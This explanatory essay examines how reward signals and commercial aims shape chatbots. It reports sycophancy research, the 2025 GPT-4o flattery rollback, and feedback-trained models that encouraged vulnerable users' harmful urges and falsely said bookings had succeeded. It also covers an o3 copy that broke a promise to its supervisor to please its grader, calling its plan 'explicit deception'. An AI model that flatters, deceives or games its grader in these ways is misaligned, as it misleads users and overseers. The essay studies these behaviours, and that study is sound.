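OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes a tool that helps people learn something or solve a problem "and then get back to [their lives]". OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether people did what they came to do than about clicks or time spent, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked.

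In the same statement, OpenAI says that it does pay attention to whether people return each day, week or month, and that it expects people who find ChatGPT helpful to subscribe. Return visits and subscriptions are both indirect measures of whether ChatGPT helps people. A woman may come back every night because ChatGPT is teaching her Spanish or because it always takes her side against her sister, and her visits would look the same in either case. Social media staff also describe retention as a central goal, so OpenAI's statement distinguishes ChatGPT from a social media feed less than it first appears to.

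OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, says the company wants models that are useful and safe, but also wants to protect itself from "legal and reputational harm". In March 2026 OpenAI said that benefiting humanity was its own goal and not one it wanted its models to pursue independently. It wanted them instead to follow the *Model Spec* and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

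Chatbot designers have two sets of intentions, one about society and one about the model's behaviour. A model could behave exactly as OpenAI intended and still have effects on society that OpenAI did not want.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its models, which include the chatbot Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We go back to such a person because they improve our lives, not because we feel compelled to. This describes the difference between the Spanish learner and the woman with the sister well, but a company still needs a way to measure it.

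### How ratings become answers

A company usually trains a chatbot in three stages:

1. The model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text.
2. It learns to imitate example answers, written by people or by other models.
3. It writes answers of its own, which the company's *reward signals* rate. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

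OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions its reward signals are based on, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, so the third stage resembles a feed's ranking formula, except that the weighted signals change the model itself.

Asking people to rate every answer would take too long, so companies often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this can produce *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In a common type of reward model, the scores of two answers are related to people's preferences like this:

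chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Training then changes how likely the model is to give each answer:

new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how hard the company trains the model towards high scores. Real training only approximates this formula.

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false. Before this stage, the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user the other 70%. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, it scores 0.41 higher than the correction, and each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

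| Training pressure (β) | Agreement if 60% of raters prefer it | Agreement if 60% of raters prefer the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into near-certain agreement with the user, although nobody at the company wanted the model to mislead anyone. The raters may not share the user's mistake and may just like answers that sound supportive. Training has less effect if the model starts out sure of the facts. For example, if it agreed only 1% of the time at first, a β of 5 would raise that to 7%.

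Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. The same objective can therefore make a chatbot more or less honest, depending on the question.

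Newer reward models may have less of this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five on questions they could answer correctly when the user made no suggestion. All five favoured agreement to some extent once the user suggested an answer, but the four newer ones did much better than the oldest.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The company wanted the model's personality to feel more intuitive, but the updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

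OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It had also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a user asks whether to quit his job to sell novelty hats. The main signal gives a frank answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9 points. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the frank answer has the higher total, 1.15 to 1.05. At a weight of 0.8, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.32 to 1.24.

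OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests the company used to approve a launch measured it. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Managers relied on the test results over the experts' impressions and approved the launch, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

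By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a chatbot gets before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on Tuesday, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

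This is the closest a chatbot company has come to running the first comparison, in which the objective changes and the intentions do not. OpenAI made both versions of the model, and its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, yet the new training signals still changed the model's behaviour. But OpenAI changed several things at once, and its explanation was an "early assessment" of its own mistake. It gave no figures for how much more sycophantic the model had become or how many people acted on bad advice. The episode is good evidence that training signals change what a chatbot says, but only weak evidence of how the change affected users.

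The rollback counts against the strong form of the causal claim, since OpenAI withdrew a model that had done well in its A/B test. OpenAI took four days to do this, while Facebook kept its harmful weight on angry reactions for three years. A company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same as OpenAI, because users were mocking the update in public. Either way, people chose to withdraw the model despite its test results. OpenAI then promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to test for sycophancy before launch.

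### Flattery that was there before the ratings

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that companies should optimise language models for users' well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable result of rewarding affirmation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that much of it can appear before training rewards it. The developers of three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, had released a copy from each stage of training, and the team ran three sycophancy tests on every copy.

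By the end of the imitation stage, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after training on people's preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The imitation stage also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training, and included the most sycophantic datasets.

OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions more often after a final training stage that did not reward such agreement, a result that would have been hard to forecast from the objective. In one of the tests, users describe their background and beliefs and then ask which of two opinions the model supports. The model agreed with the user 82% of the time after preference training and 94% after the final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers.

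Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may be more to blame for flattery than users' preferences. If so, designers have an influence over chatbots that they don't have over a feed. In the imitation stage, the objective is only to copy the examples, so a developer who wants a franker model can choose franker examples. But many of these examples were written by other AI models that companies had trained on people's preferences, so the small models may have copied flattery that preference training produced.

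The finding is also compatible with OpenAI's account. GPT-4o could have been somewhat sycophantic before anyone rated its answers, and become much more so when OpenAI added the thumbs signal.

### Training on users' approval

Outsiders can't rerun the GPT-4o update, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar small-scale experiment. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to be safe, and had other language models play users who gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected feedback on the new version, and repeated the process.

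There were four kinds of conversation. Some users wanted support for harmful urges, such as taking drugs, and some were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time. Others asked political questions that hinted at their own views. The rest wanted to book a ticket through a tool that returned an error they could not see.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users' harmful urges, left out the risks of harmful choices, agreed with extreme political views and falsely told people that their bookings had succeeded. These users were designed to reward such answers, so the result shows what a model will learn from bad feedback but doesn't measure how common that feedback is.

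Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the first kind of conversation vulnerable, meaning that these users would reward the model for encouraging their harmful urges. The model learned to recognise them from details in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This kind of harm would be very hard to find in an A/B test, because in a trial with 1,000 users only about 20 would get dangerous answers, and they would be among the most satisfied.

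Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples barely reduced the harm in these conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

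When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Training had rewarded only the advice, not the reasoning, so a chatbot's stated concern for its users is no better as evidence than a company's mission statement.

### Competing for an audience

Businesses and politicians can also train chatbots to win customers or votes. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each item a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the winning version, and in one method also on the readers' comments. They told the models to stay truthful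 throughout.

With the second method, the trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests. The table shows how often another AI model detected unwanted content before and after training.

| Task | Unwanted content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
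| Elections | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Social media | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates went up. El and Zou correctly report the largest increase as 188.6% more disinformation, which amounts to about three extra posts in every hundred. In one such post, Qwen or Llama raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The exception was Llama on the social media task, where it won more often and spread less disinformation. With the same task and objective, competing for attention made Llama more truthful and the other model less truthful.

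Some of the paper's headline figures should also be read with care. For elections, it pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain came from one model, Llama, and the rise from another, Qwen.

The improvement in persuasion carried over to people in the one case El and Zou tested. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This doesn't show that they were drawn to false claims, since most of the model's pitches contained none. Training a third model on randomly chosen versions would help show how much of the change came from selecting winners and how much from the extra training.

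These results support the weak form of the causal claim for chatbots. The researchers' instruction to be truthful was a clear statement of intent, and in most cases training for approval slightly weakened its effect.

### Aims that nobody chose

A feed's program sorts posts by its formula, whereas a trained model's objective shapes it only during training. What the model learns may differ from both what the designers wanted and what the objective measured. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right, which had usually led to the coin.

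In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a more worrying aim of this sort, that of doing whatever the model believes its grader rewards. A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. As long as the grader rewards good work, a model with this aim would get the same score as one that had learned to do the task well, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them in training.

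The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leaders by changing what models believed about each. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

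| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy followed the grader in both cases, even though this went against OpenAI's leaders. In one example, its reasoning included a statement that leadership treated broken commitments as failures, a conclusion that the grader would run tests, and a description of its own plan as "explicit deception".

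Højmark and colleagues tested whether the late copy was just better at remembering the documents by giving both copies documents in which other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, disagreed about coding style. The two copies' responses differed much less on these documents, so the change mainly concerned the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests but smaller or uncertain on the other two. The copies tested were not the versions of o3 that the public used, and safety training might have changed the result.

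The finding makes it harder to forecast a chatbot's behaviour from its objective. Two models could get the same score on an objective, one because it does honest work and the other because it expects a grader to check, but they would behave differently from each other once they believed nobody was checking. The finding also weakens the case for relying on the designers' intentions, because the late copy had information about what its developers wanted and acted against it.

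### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2025 OpenAI argued that its goals matched its users' goals because people who got real help would subscribe. A subscriber who gets an answer in two minutes pays the same as one who chats for two hours, and costs less to serve. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. The labelled advertisements appeared below the answers. OpenAI promised that they would not influence the answers and said that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The same month, Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of advertisements.

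OpenAI's commercial aim has changed while its stated intentions have not, which makes it a useful case to watch. If someone asks for a hotel in Lisbon, ChatGPT could recommend one straight away or ask five questions first. The longer conversation has more places for an advertisement, so it may now earn more than it costs.

As with a feed, the choice of which version to launch would be enough to affect the answers, even if nobody broke OpenAI's promise. If managers kept whichever version earned the most from free users, they might end up with one that ends every answer with a tempting question.

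An audit that checks only whether advertisements carry labels would miss this. Auditors could ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements, and compare the length of the answers, the follow-up questions and the brands recommended. But if OpenAI trains one model for everybody, pressure from advertising would change the answers for subscribers too, and both sets of accounts would get similar answers. The audit would also have to follow ChatGPT over time and compare it with a chatbot that carries no advertisements.

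In 1998, Sergey Brin and Larry Page worried that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers. This worry applies more strongly to chatbots, because a user who suspects a search engine of bias can scroll down to other results, while a chatbot asked for a hotel may name only one.

### Will chatbots repeat social media?

Tristan Harris expects AI to follow the path of social media, because companies are again competing for users and market share. The journalist John Burn-Murdoch, the philosopher Dan Williams and Alex Kotran, who runs an education charity, made the opposite forecast in 2026, arguing that chatbots tend to moderate people's opinions because companies build them to be useful.

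Both sides reason from the objective, but they disagree about what it is. If chatbot companies mainly need to give good answers, they are much like Adam Smith's baker, because a programmer or lawyer who gets bad answers will go elsewhere. If they mainly need people to keep coming back, they are closer to a social network. Finding that chatbots moderate opinion would therefore count against Harris's forecast but support his view that incentives predict effects.

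There is good evidence that chatbots can moderate beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the researchers had told the model to argue against the theory. Without that instruction, a chatbot may respond differently to someone looking for agreement.

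The tests by Yang and colleagues are closer to the second situation. When users had described their beliefs, the three finished models chose the opinion that matched the user's in 92–94% of cases, where 50% would be neutral. Yang and colleagues also cite research linking sycophantic chatbots to more extreme attitudes and greater overconfidence. The models they tested were small and had to choose between two opinions, whereas a large commercial chatbot could explain both.

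Both forecasts could be right about different conversations. Someone who asks what a carbon tax does may get a summary of mainstream economics, whatever their politics, while someone who opens with a rant against carbon taxes may get the same argument back in politer words. Researchers could test this by asking a chatbot the same question with a left-wing user biography, a right-wing one and none at all. If the answers stay the same, the chatbot should pull people towards a common position, but if they follow the biography, it should push people apart. To measure the effect on opinion, researchers would also have to give some people a chatbot for several months and compare them with others who don't have one.

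A chatbot could also calm political arguments and still harm some of its users. Yang and colleagues note that sycophancy has featured in reports of reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, and that some of these cases led to lawsuits against OpenAI. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but said such failures were rare. If they affected one in 100,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, they would still affect 5,000 people, and a study of average political opinion would not detect the harm.
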